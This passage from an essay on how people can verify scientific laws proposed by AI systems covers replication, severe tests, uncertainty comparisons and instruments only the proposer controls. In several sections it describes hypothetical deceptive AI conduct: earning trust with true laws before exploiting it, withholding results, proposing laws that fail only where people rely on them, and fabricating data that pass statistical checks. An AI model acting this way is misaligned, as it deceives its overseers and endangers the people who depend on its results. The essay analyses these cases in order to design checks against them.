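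Two searches and a derivation on paper all lead to this equation, which supports its form. However, simulations that used the formula became unstable, even though its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the true values. Jakhar and colleagues explain that the formula fails to capture important transfers of energy between large and small scales. Each step of a simulation starts from the result of the last, so such errors can build up. Comparing predictions with stored data alone would not have revealed this problem.

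The most independent test of the equation in a full ocean model came from Paris. In *Assessing Data-Driven Eddy-Parameterizations in an Atlantic Sector Model*, Kamm, Perezhogin and colleagues put the smoothed version into NEMO, an ocean model with separate code. They simulated an idealized Atlantic on a quarter-degree grid, tuned γ, and compared the results with a run on a grid four times finer. The equation improved the eddy energy and the large-scale circulation, and its average ocean state was about as good as an existing physics-based method's.

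Kamm and colleagues also tested a neural network from Zanna's group, trained on a realistic global simulation. It improved none of their measures. The network does not use the size of the grid squares, so its errors varied with the local spacing, whereas the equation includes that spacing in κ. The comparison favours equations over networks, although a network given the grid spacing might have done better.

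Four of the five authors work in France. The fifth, Pavel Perezhogin, is at Zanna's institute in New York and led the MOM6 study, so the test is only partly independent.

None of these studies checked the equation against measured currents. They all judged it against a more detailed simulation, so their tests could have missed an error common to ocean models. Shi, Perezhogin and colleagues (2026), again including Zanna, coupled the filtered equation to a model of the atmosphere in *Impact of Data-Driven Eddy Parameterization on Climate State*. With γ set to 2.0, the ocean's kinetic energy rose by about 13%. Their simulated planet has a single wall of land from pole to pole, broken by one channel, so they could not compare the result directly with the real ocean.

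### Black holes and catalysts

Astronomers have directly measured the masses of only about 150 supermassive black holes. They estimate others from the properties of the surrounding galaxies, most often from σ, a measure of how much the speeds of stars near the centre vary. In 2023 Jin and Davis used the measured masses to search for better relations in *Discovering Black Hole Mass Scaling Relations with Symbolic Regression*. One of the best combines σ with the share of the galaxy that lies in its central bulge and the density at the edge of the black hole's sphere of influence, the region where its gravity dominates. The scatter in mass fell from about 0.3 to 0.083 on a logarithmic scale, or from a factor of 2 to 1.2.

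Jin and Davis measured this improvement on the same black holes they had used in the search, and with so few of them, a flexible search can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. An outside group could test the relation by keeping its constants fixed and predicting newly measured masses. The density would be an awkward input because it depends on the size of the sphere of influence, which depends on the black hole's mass. For a black hole of unknown mass, the group would have to work out the density and the mass together. Calculating the density from a mass already measured would include part of the answer in the input.

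For a catalyst, the tester can choose new samples instead of waiting for astronomers to measure them. Weng and colleagues (2020) wanted perovskite oxides that speed up the release of oxygen when an electric current splits water. According to *New Catalysis Descriptor Discovered by Interpretable Machine Learning*, they made and measured 23 perovskites and 11 other oxides, and symbolic regression then found that a simple ratio, μ/t, tracked the activity. Here μ is the octahedral factor r_B/r_X and t is Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, so a chemist can calculate the ratio from three ionic radii:

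μ/t = √2 × r_B(r_B + r_X) / (r_X(r_A + r_X))

The team used the ratio to pick four promising oxides with high activity from 3,545 candidates. It also made the ones containing caesium, which were new to the literature. This tested the formula on new samples, but the laboratory that proposed the formula ran the test.

The team also tried μ/t on measurements that another laboratory had published in 2011. The average error of μ/t was 21.0 thousandths of an electronvolt and its correlation with activity was 0.928, compared with 20.6 and 0.923 for that laboratory's earlier rule based on electrons. The samples and instruments were independent of the team, which did only the analysis. The correlation supports the form of the relation but doesn't test its constants, because a correlation doesn't depend on the slope or intercept of the line that links μ/t to activity.

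### Two cases from 2009

The robot Adam studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes from other organisms to guess which gene produced each enzyme, then grew strains that lacked the gene and measured how their growth changed. In *Science* in 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam had confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes.

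The team checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand. For three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, they purified the proteins and tested whether these carried out the predicted reaction. The results agreed with Adam's, and a fault in the robot's growth measurements could not have produced that agreement, because the second method did not use them. However, the team was not independent, since it had built the robot. Adam's hypotheses were also not equations. A claim that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme has no constants that could be refitted to make it match new data.

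The same issue of *Science* carried a paper by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University. Their program searched for physical laws in recordings of moving objects such as carts on springs, a pendulum, and a chaotic double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. It looked for combinations of positions and speeds that stayed constant as the objects moved, and it found the standard formulas for their energy.

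Looking for constant quantities is harder than it sounds, because some formulas stay constant whatever the pendulum does. For any angle θ, sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required a formula to predict how changes in one variable relate to changes in another. If a pendulum's energy E depends on its angle θ and its angular speed ω, and E stays constant, then small changes must satisfy

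Δθ/Δω = −(∂E/∂ω) / (∂E/∂θ)

The program calculated the left side from the recordings and the right side from each candidate formula, and preferred the formulas for which the two agreed.

Schmidt and Lipson presented the search as needing no prior knowledge of physics, but in a 2012 comment Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the scoring rule already incorporated Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, and Newton's second law. For the pendulum, dividing one of Hamilton's equations by the other gives exactly the condition above. The program had therefore searched for formulas that obeyed known physics, which makes its success less surprising.

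Hillar and Sommer's criticism does not invalidate the formulas, which would still work in another laboratory. A double pendulum with different weights and rods needs different constants, but the tester can calculate these from the masses and lengths, so the law is the same. Repeating the experiment with more pendulums could not have exposed the hidden assumption, because a replication tests the equation, not how the program found it. Hillar and Sommer found the problem by analyzing the scoring rule mathematically.

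### Testing an equation by using it

Most of the people who built on these equations needed a component for a larger model. They had strong reason to adjust constants, add filters or change thresholds until the equation worked, and little reason to publish how well it performed before those changes. Such work can show that an equation's form is useful, but it is a poor way to expose a false law because the testers fix failures as they find them.

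No test in this section combines independent researchers, new physical measurements and unchanged constants. Tests of the perovskite factor τ come closer, because other groups have applied it to compounds its discoverers did not have, though sometimes with different radii or a different threshold. A co-author's laboratory did the experiment for the gene-copying equation from IGSR.

Full independent replication seems uncommon even for equations that attract attention, though a handful of well-known equations is too few to give a reliable rate. Some tests may also be missed because the people who run them don't think of them as replications. For example, a search for the name of the equation Kim and Shin tested would not find their abstract.

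Groups that adopt an equation could make their work much more informative, with almost no extra effort, by testing the equation with its published constants before refitting them. Grundner and colleagues did this with ERA5. Without that step, readers would have seen only the refitted equation's success.

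## What a passed test and a failed test establish

Suppose another laboratory properly tests the law, keeping the published constants but using its own instruments and staff, and the law passes. According to premise 4, people may then use the law for their intended purpose, but whether they should depends on how closely that purpose resembles the test.

### A pendulum released at 60 degrees

The textbook law for a pendulum is T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The release angle does not appear in it, although wide swings take longer than narrow ones. If θ is the release angle in radians, the true period is longer than the law predicts by a factor of about

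1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072

For a one-metre pendulum, the law predicts 2.006 seconds at every angle:

| Release angle | True period (seconds) | Excess over the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.010 | 0.2% |
| 20° | 2.021 | 0.8% |
| 30° | 2.041 | 1.7% |
| 60° | 2.153 | 7.3% |

A laboratory that can time a pendulum's swing to within 1% will pass the law at 10 degrees and reject it at 60, and both results are sound. The pass shows that the law is right to within roughly 1% for swings of about 10 degrees. It gives no information about wider swings, and it can't distinguish an exact law from one that is 0.2% wrong.

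The meaning of the failure depends on the range over which the proposer claimed the law holds. If the claim covered only small swings, the result at 60 degrees does not count against it, just as wrong answers for sulfides do not count against the perovskite factor τ. If the proposer stated no range, the claim was false. The proposer can then narrow it to "within 1% for swings up to 20 degrees", but that is a new claim.

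The pass at 10 degrees is also very weak evidence that the law is exact. Suppose the timing has a standard error of 0.5%, and the laboratory therefore accepts any result within about 1% of the prediction. An exact law would pass 95% of the time, and this law, which is 0.2% off, would pass 93% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the law is exact, rather than 0.2% off, by only 1.02. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 proposed laws, each pass multiplied the odds by 9.5 because those tests had a good chance of catching the laws' errors.

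### Choosing conditions in which a wrong law would fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) on the idea of a *severe* test. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a result that fit the claim less well had the claim been false. The same measurement can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another.

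Suppose the laboratory finds that the period at 10 degrees is 0.2% longer than predicted, again with a standard error of 0.5%. If the law really understated the period by δ percent, the probability of seeing a gap larger than 0.2% would be Φ((δ − 0.2)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability measures how severely the result tests the claim that the error is smaller than δ:

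| Claim about the law's error | Severity |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.3% | 58% |
| Less than 0.5% | 73% |
| Less than 1% | 95% |
| Less than 1.5% | 99.5% |

The result is good evidence that the error is below 1% but poor evidence that it is below 0.3%, even though the observed gap was 0.2%.

A tester can make the test more severe by choosing conditions where the rival formulas' predictions differ more. If a rival formula adds the θ²/16 term, the two predictions differ 36 times as much at 60 degrees as at 10. The number of measurements needed to tell the formulas apart is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so a test at 60 degrees needs about 1,300 times fewer measurements than one at 10.

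Testing a law farther from the original data does not always make the test more severe. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that search for equations, gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, a difference of 0.05% that slight noise would hide. At x = 2, it adds 0.69 to 4, a difference of 17%. A tester who moved from small values of x to very large ones would make the test much easier to pass.

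Kahlmeyer and colleagues also show a case in which a distant test works well. They fitted a polynomial to temperatures from the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling, and it matched them closely. But it predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. PySR, given the same task, found a formula that predicted the later temperatures much better. The true relation was Newton's law of cooling, in which the temperature difference between the object and the room shrinks by a fixed percentage each minute.

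Even here, a late measurement exposes only some errors. Suppose coffee at 90 °C is cooling in a room at 20 °C, and one formula predicts that the temperature gap shrinks by 3% per minute while another predicts 4%. Their predictions differ by about 7 degrees after half an hour, but after four hours both predict that the coffee is at room temperature. A measurement at four hours would refute the polynomial, but both of these formulas would pass.

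Kahlmeyer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by judging programs on whether they recover known formulas. This is a sensible way to compare programs, but a new law has no known correct formula to check it against. The tester has to think of specific ways the law might be wrong and look for conditions that would reveal each error. Spreading the measurements widely is the best protection against errors nobody has thought of, though it is weaker than testing for a specific error.

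### Fitting old facts and predicting new ones

A law's agreement with the data it was derived from is not a severe test, because symbolic regression would have returned some well-fitting formula whatever the data had been. Kahlmeyer and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing Popper's view that a theory earns confidence by surviving demanding tests rather than by fitting facts in hindsight.

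A fact that was already known can still test a law if it could not have shaped the law. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Albert Einstein's theory of gravity gave the right figure in 1915, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour, because the theory had no constant that Einstein could adjust to match the figure.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a language model had already seen the result it appears to predict, as with Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails. Testing a law against measurements made after the system stated it avoids this doubt.

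### Trust in a law and trust in its source

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that the norms of science require researchers to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever its source. Nautilus's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, an essay by the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, repeats one of Merton's examples, that an Anglophobe can't repeal the law of gravitation. This norm allows people to accept a law proposed by an AI system they distrust, though accepting the law gives them little reason to trust the system.

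A verified law is a small sample of what the system might propose. Suppose twenty of its laws in a row pass tests that no false law could pass. A statistician could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of its laws are false, provided that the twenty were a random sample and the system keeps working in the same way. Either condition may fail. An honest system may move from a field with plenty of data to one with very little. A deceptive system could propose true laws while the stakes are low, to earn a reputation that it would use later.

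The system can also mislead people by what it leaves out. For example, it might propose an exact equation for how a battery's charging time depends on the current. If high currents also make the battery catch fire after a few hundred charges, every test of the charging time will still pass, because the equation only predicts charging time. A tester has to ask what else matters to the people who will use the battery, and measure that too. A system could also report ten accurate laws about one material and withhold an equally accurate law about a better one, and testing the ten would not reveal the omission.

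### A law that fails only where people use it

The hardest case for premise 4 is a law that is accurate wherever laboratories can test it and wrong where people will rely on it. Suppose an AI system proposes a law for the wear of a protective coating on bridge cables: d = 2t, where d is the thickness lost in micrometres and t is the time in years. The true relation is

d = 2t + (t/10)⁶

Several independent laboratories test the law for two years. By then the extra term is 0.00006 micrometres, less than the width of an atom, so the law passes every time. Engineers apply a coating 200 micrometres thick, expecting it to lose 60 micrometres in thirty years, but it is gone after about 23 years.

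An honest system that had only two years of data could make the same mistake. A deceptive system would need information the laboratories lacked, perhaps from theory or simulation, so the danger grows with the gap in understanding between the system and its testers. Keeping formulas short gives no protection, because this false law is shorter than the true one, although Bengio and colleagues expect hidden instructions to make a theory longer and therefore less probable.

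Engineers could have prevented the failure by testing the law under the conditions of use, or by using it only under the conditions of the test. Testing under the conditions of use, however, would have delayed the bridge by thirty years. Engineers can speed up ageing by heating the coating or exposing it to salt, but they then depend on a second law that relates a week of harsh treatment to a year on the bridge. Somebody has to test that law as well, and it should not come from the same system as the first.

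The second rule makes a law much less useful. People want Kepler's law because it gives the period of a planet that nobody has timed yet, and a coating law that holds for only two years doesn't help someone designing a bridge to last for decades. The rule also excludes more than it seems to when a law has many inputs. If tests cover the middle 80% of the working range of each of ten inputs, and the inputs vary independently, they cover only about 11% of the combinations that will occur in use.

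A cheaper compromise is to keep testing while people use the law. Nuclear reactor operators place samples of the vessel's steel closer to the core than the vessel wall, so the samples age first. On the bridge, test cables would have lost 27 micrometres of coating after twelve years instead of the predicted 24, leaving about a decade to act. This works because the coating fails gradually. If it failed suddenly, test cables started two years early would give only two years' warning. Even a long warning can come too late for the first users, as with a drug that causes harm decades later.

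A passed test justifies relying on a law for uses that resemble the test, at the precision of the test. Relying on it further requires another reason to think it holds outside the tested range, such as a theory that explains why the law holds. If that theory also comes from the AI system, people must again trust the system.

### What one failed test does to a good law

A single failure may come from a faulty measurement instead of a faulty law. A prediction depends on background assumptions as well as on the law, so a failure does not show which of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* credit this point to Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

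Suppose a law has a 90% probability of being true and is given a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, meaning that the test fails 5% of true laws and 90% of false ones. Failing multiplies the odds that the law is true by 5/90, which lowers the probability to 33%. If the laboratory also has a 10% chance of making a blunder that would fail any law, true laws fail 14.5% of the time and false ones 91%. The probability after one failure is then 59%, so the law is still more likely to be true than false.

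Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the sapphire and laser experiments, argued that in some disputes nobody can find out by experiment alone whether a laboratory made a mistake.

### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set vibrating very slightly, and he looked for moments when two bars far apart responded together. The waves seemed to arrive about 1,000 times as often as theory allowed, according to the Nautilus essay. His results were still credible enough for several groups to build their own detectors, but six experiments found nothing.

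When the six new detectors did not reproduce Weber's result, physicists could conclude either that Weber was wrong or that the new detectors did not work. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depended on whether strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, which the detectors were supposed to find out. Collins named this circle the *experimenter's regress*. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that experiments require skill that people can't fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has performed one properly is its result. When the result is in dispute, the argument about whose experiment was competent can go on forever.

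The regress does not always arise. Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and everybody could tell whether a laser worked because a working one could vaporize concrete.

Franklin answered Collins in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perovic, lists the reasons that physicists had for believing the critics:

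- The critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, whether Weber or the critics applied it.
- Weber preferred that method because he thought the real waves might last longer than expected. The critics tried it on their own data and still found nothing.
- The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results.
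- Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart, which no passing wave could have caused.

Weber also suggested that his bar might have been in an unusually sensitive state, in which a weak wave could release stored energy. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this idea in 1973. For two months they fed in pulses too small to detect, and none became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, expecting the first to produce the largest response if it released stored energy, but all five responses looked the same.

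Collins thought that calibration did not have to end the argument, because Weber could have defended his results for longer by denying that an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Collins also noted that other specialists had criticized all but one of the six negative experiments. He thought the dispute closed around 1975 because one critic, Richard Garwin, stated flatly in print that Weber was wrong, and more hesitant critics followed.

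Franklin and Collins later wrote a chapter together, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016). In it they still disagree about what persuaded the physicists, but no longer about deep principles. Collins denies he ever argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's. The coincidences between records four hours apart show that Weber's method could find a signal where there was none, whatever a gravitational wave looks like. But Collins is right that calibration shows only that an instrument responds to the known signal. If the unknown signal might be different, the tester also needs an argument that the two are similar enough.

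For most explicit laws, that argument is easy to make. The pendulum tester can check the stopwatch against a radio time signal and the ruler against another ruler, and neither check depends on assumptions about pendulums. The regress is a problem for laws about effects that nobody has observed in any other way, or about materials that are hard to make. For years, nobody could tell whether attempts to make the iodide Cs₂AgBiI₆ in bulk had failed because of the compound or because of the chemists.

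An exact equation can help show that an instrument works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the spots of light Galileo discovered near Jupiter moved like a small planetary system and obeyed Kepler's third law, which a flaw in his primitive telescope would be unlikely to produce. A complicated prediction that comes out right supports both the law and the instrument, unless the proposer built or calibrated the instrument.

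When a laboratory fails to replicate a result, the proposer can always find something to criticize in the test, and an AI system could produce plausible criticisms faster than anyone could investigate them. The proposer and the laboratory can prevent much of this dispute by agreeing before the test which known signals the instrument has to detect, how they will analyse the data, and what result would count as a failure.

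A record of failure also affects which claims people test. When Weber published new defences of his results in 1976 and 1977, other physicists cited them only seven times in the following years, and nobody tried to answer them. They did take his later proposal about detecting neutrinos seriously enough to criticize it and run experiments. A true law from an AI system with a bad record might go untested.

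### Deciding whether two results disagree

Laboratories need a rule for when two measurements differ by more than their errors can explain. In comparisons between laboratories, metrologists often use the number

E_n = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their *expanded* uncertainties, which are usually twice the standard uncertainty. The range from U below a result to U above it should contain the true value about 95% of the time. An E_n of 1 or less counts as agreement.

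Suppose an AI system reports that a force falls with distance raised to the power 2.00 ± 0.04, and a second laboratory measures 2.09 ± 0.05. Then

E_n = 0.09 / √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.09 / 0.064 = 1.4

so the results disagree. This assumes that both laboratories quoted expanded uncertainties. If they quoted standard ones, each U is twice as large, E_n falls to 0.7, and the same figures agree. A replication report that gives only "±0.05" is therefore incomplete.

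A low E_n may also reflect a poor measurement. If the second laboratory had reported 2.09 ± 0.20, E_n would be 0.44, and the law would pass because the measurement was too imprecise to reveal a disagreement. If both laboratories use the same faulty ruler, the shared error cancels in x₁ − x₂ and E_n is too low. A high E_n does not show which result is wrong, because the formula treats the two symmetrically.

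### One balance in two laboratories

Such a disagreement can be hard to resolve, as measurements of the gravitational constant G show. G sets the strength of gravity in Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Physicists have measured it for more than 225 years, and their modern values still differ by more than the stated errors allow. One of the highest, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, was 6.67554 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with a standard uncertainty of 0.00016 × 10⁻¹¹ in the same units.

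In 2016 the BIPM sent its torsion balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland so that a different team could repeat the measurement. In the balance, four small masses hang from a metal strip about as thick as a human hair, and four larger masses stand around them on a turntable. The large masses attract the small ones, which twists the strip. The team can let the strip twist and measure the angle, or apply a voltage that holds it still and calculate the force from the voltage.

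Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work at NIST, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value. According to NIST's April 2026 account, a colleague therefore altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret number and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but stopped when he realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it during a conference talk in July 2024.

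The team's value is 6.67387, about 0.025% below the French one. (NIST gives the gap as 0.0235%.) Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026) reports an uncertainty of 0.0057%, or 0.00038. If that is a standard uncertainty, doubling both figures gives

E_n = 0.00167 / √(0.00032² + 0.00076²) = 2.0

so one instrument has given two results that clearly disagree. The new value does agree with the internationally recommended one, 6.67430 ± 0.00015, with an E_n of 0.5.

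In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026) describe their work as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G and as an independent verification. In *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, Kumar (2026) objects that the replication is not independent because it used the same balance. The two measurement teams also overlapped, since the physicist Clive Speake is an author of both results.

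Sharing the instrument would have weakened a pass, because a flaw in the balance could have produced the same wrong value twice, but it makes the failure more informative. A new balance of a different design would have added one more discordant value with many possible explanations. Using the same balance leaves fewer, including the changes the NIST team made. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the team had replaced the disk that carries the small masses, rewritten the software and added a set of sapphire masses to the copper ones. It also found effects that earlier work had missed, including slight irregularities in the shape of the masses. But nobody has identified the main cause of the gap.

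This disagreement has not led physicists to abandon Newton's law. It concerns the fourth digit of the gravitational constant, and NIST considers an overlooked experimental error the most likely explanation. Terry Quinn, who led the French measurement, told Scientific American that for most purposes the recommended value "is as good as we need at the moment". A result can therefore fail a comparison between laboratories and still be accurate enough for most purposes.

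### When laboratories understate their errors

The disagreement could also mean that the quoted uncertainties are too small. Kumar analysed the sixteen measurements behind the recommended value and found that, even without the French result, their uncertainties would have to be about three times larger to account for the scatter. The committee that recommends the value multiplies these uncertainties by 3.9.

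If the French uncertainty is three times larger than stated, E_n for the two results falls from 2.0 to 1.4, which is still a disagreement. If both uncertainties are three times larger, it falls to 0.7. But the NIST team had already enlarged its uncertainty to reflect the scatter among its own datasets, so tripling it would partly count the same problem twice.

If a laboratory rejects laws at the usual 5% level but its real errors are three times as large as it believes, it will reject a correct law about half the time. The specialists who measure the gravitational constant G are among the most careful experimenters in physics, and a laboratory testing an unfamiliar AI-generated equation may well do worse. Tripling every uncertainty as a precaution would prevent these false alarms, but detecting an error of the same size in the law would then take nine times as many measurements.

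### Using the pattern of a failure to find its cause

A tester who gets a surprising result can often locate the fault by changing the conditions and watching how the gap responds. Suppose a one-metre pendulum takes 1.5% longer than the law T = 2π√(L/g) predicts. The laboratory's ruler may read short, the experimenter may have measured only to the top of a six-centimetre ball, or the law may be wrong because it ignores a release angle of 28 degrees. The table shows the gap that each fault would produce on its own:

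| Fault | One metre | Four metres | One metre, half the release angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler reads 3% short | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Length measured to the top of the ball | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Law ignores the release angle | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Two further measurements are enough to tell the three apart, and only the last pattern counts against the law.

Kumar applied similar reasoning to the NIST balance. In every configuration, letting the strip twist gave a slightly higher value of G than holding it still with a voltage. A calibration error would be proportional to the gravitational pull, so it should have been less than half as large with the light sapphire masses as with the copper ones. But the unexplained torque was about the same for both, roughly 1.9 trillionths of a newton metre. This suggests a constant unwanted force in the apparatus. However, Kumar treated the four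 differences as independent, which they may not be.

Such a force would change the measured value of G by about 0.006% with the copper masses, so it can't account for most of the 0.025% gap between the two laboratories. The copper and sapphire results, which NIST called virtually identical, differed by 0.015% with the voltage on, and that difference also needs an explanation. Kumar proposes moving the large masses closer or farther away to distinguish a constant force from a calibration error. If the gravitational pull doubles, the percentage error in G will halve if a constant force caused it and stay the same if a calibration error did.

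## When only the proposing system can run the experiment

The NIST team could repeat the French measurement of G because the BIPM shipped its balance to Maryland. Other instruments can't be moved, or their owners won't lend them. Premise 5 requires that some group outside the proposer's control can run the test. Without such a group, others can read the equation but must rely on the proposer for the measurements.

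### Why nobody else might be able to run it

| Reason | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The facility is unique or very expensive | The James Webb Space Telescope, which cost about $10 billion | Money, or time on the instrument for outsiders |
| The proposer won't share its equipment or materials | A catalyst with a secret recipe | The owner's consent, or a rival's own version |
| The procedure is too fast or intricate for people | A robot that adjusts forty valves a hundred times a second | A second robot and the first one's program |
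| The event won't happen again | One particular supernova | Nothing |
| The law or safety rules forbid it | Work on live smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world may keep | A change in the rules, which may be unwise |

Only a one-off event makes repetition permanently impossible, and even then the law may be testable. In February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen neutrinos from an exploding star. Nobody can record that burst again, but astronomers can test a law about such bursts on the next nearby explosion, which they expect within decades.

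A robot's procedure may be easier to copy than a person's because its program is already written down. The Moscow group that measured sapphire could not write down everything it knew. Agent "skills" are often simple text files that tell an AI agent how to carry out a task, and Google DeepMind describes them as a way to make some of this practical knowledge portable. The owner still has to release the files, and a second laboratory that uses them also copies any mistakes in them.

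Independent groups may be able to use a facility even if it is the only one of its kind. Astronomers anywhere can apply for time on the Webb telescope, choose their own targets and analyse their own data. A flaw in the telescope's mirror would affect all their observations, but the proposer of a law would not control what the others observe.

### What happens to the argument

Suppose an AI system runs the only furnace that can grow a certain crystal, and it publishes a law for how the crystal's electrical resistance depends on temperature. Premise 1 still holds, because anyone can use the law to calculate the resistance at 50 degrees. But an outsider can compare the result only with readings that the system reports. The evidence depends on the system, so premise 3 fails. If the law passes the test, people are justified in relying on it only as far as they trust the system's measurements,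 but the argument was supposed to make trust in the system unnecessary.

More data from the same source can't make up for this. Let f be the probability that the reported readings would agree with the law even if it were false, because of a faulty instrument or a deception. The system's readings can multiply the odds that the law is true by at most 1/f, however many it publishes. If f is 5%, the limit is 20, and a law that started with a 1% chance of being true can reach only 17%. To get from 1% to 90%, people would need grounds for believing that f is below about 1 in 900, which would require knowing the system or its laboratory very well.

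The generator-verifier asymmetry of premise 2 also disappears. Checking was cheap because the tester could use existing equipment. Suppose the proposer's facility cost £80 million, close to the £81 million price of the UK's Materials Innovation Factory, and the search took 10,000 measurements at £100 each, for a total of £1 million. A laboratory with equivalent equipment could make the 42 measurements for a test for £4,200. A laboratory that had to build the facility first would pay £80,004,200, or 99% of the proposer's total spending.

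That comparison counts the full cost of the building against one law. If both facilities work on a thousand laws of this kind, each test costs about £84,000 and each discovery about £1.08 million, so rediscovering a law costs about 13 times as much as testing it. A second facility therefore makes sense for a whole field, but a single user of one law is unlikely to pay for it.

### Three proposers, seen from outside

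Suppose only one laboratory could hang a pendulum, and nobody had measured gravity any other way. The laboratory publishes its law with a hundred pendulum lengths and swing times. What could an outsider learn from the equation and the reported data alone?

An honest laboratory with accurate instruments reports T = 2.01√L. The outsider can refit the equation, confirm the constant and see that the times scatter around the formula about as much as expected with a stopwatch. The outsider learns little from these checks unless the other two kinds of proposer would produce different results.

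An honest laboratory with the short ruler from the earlier example reports T = 2.04√L. Every recorded length is off by the same percentage, so the data fit this law just as well, and the outsider sees nothing wrong.

Other faults show up in the data. Suppose the ruler is accurate but the laboratory measures to the top of a six-centimetre ball, so each recorded length is 3 centimetres too short. T/√L should be the same for every pendulum, but it is 2.12 for a recorded length of 25 centimetres, 2.04 for one metre and 2.01 for four metres. An outsider could spot that drift. But symbolic regression might have built the mistake into the law, as T = 2.01√(L + 0.03), which fits every reading. The only remaining clue would be the law's odd prediction that a pendulum of length zero takes a third of a second to swing.

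A dishonest proposer can select data or invent them. If it throws out every swing whose time is more than one standard deviation from the formula's prediction, about 68% of the swings remain, and their times scatter only about half as much as the stopwatch's errors should make them. An outsider who knows how large those errors usually are would notice that the fit is too close. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher found the same problem in Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants. Honest counting would match the expected ratios that closely only about 7 times in 100,000.

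A few lines of code can fabricate data by calculating each measurement from a false formula and adding random errors of the right size. No statistical test can expose the fabrication, because the data look exactly as real data would if the formula were true. Demanding raw instrument logs would make the forgery more work, though perhaps not much more for a capable AI system. An outsider's best hope of catching a false result is to find a conflict with something already known from other sources. Chemists used this approach to dispute the new materials reported by the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley.

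So the outsider can catch careless selection and some instrument faults, but can't tell an accurate laboratory from one whose instruments have a consistent error or one that fabricates its data skillfully.

### Google's 2019 quantum computer

Quantum computing has had a similar problem since 2019. The claims are about a machine's output, not a law of nature, but for a while only the company making the claim could produce the evidence.

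Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. An exact description of n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers. Google's Sycamore chip used 53 qubits. In *random circuit sampling*, the chip runs a randomly chosen sequence of operations, called a circuit, and then reads out every qubit, which gives a string of 53 zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. According to Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, Sycamore produced a million strings in about 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a conventional computer with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years.

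A second laboratory could not check this by running the circuit again and comparing strings. There are about 9 quadrillion possible strings, and Mi and Kechedzhi (2025), in *A verifiable quantum advantage*, Google's own account of its later work, concede that in a large system the same one never appears twice. Physicists use a score instead:

F = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

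A perfect machine scores 1, and random strings score 0. The ideal probabilities come from simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer. Google said this calculation was infeasible and expected it to take millions of years for the hardest circuits.

Sycamore's estimated score on those circuits was 0.00224, as if one string in 450 came from a perfect machine and the rest were random. By the sample-size formula used earlier for testing a law, detecting a score this small with 90% power takes about two million strings. A checker also needs the ideal probability of each string.

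Google therefore estimated the score from easier circuits. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) lists two kinds: *patch* circuits, which split the chip into separate parts, and *elided* circuits, which leave out some of the operations that connect the parts. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) calls such methods a "proxy of a proxy", because noise may behave differently in the full circuit. IBM is a competitor, but the objection is sound. The same problem arises when a law is used outside the range in which it has been tested.

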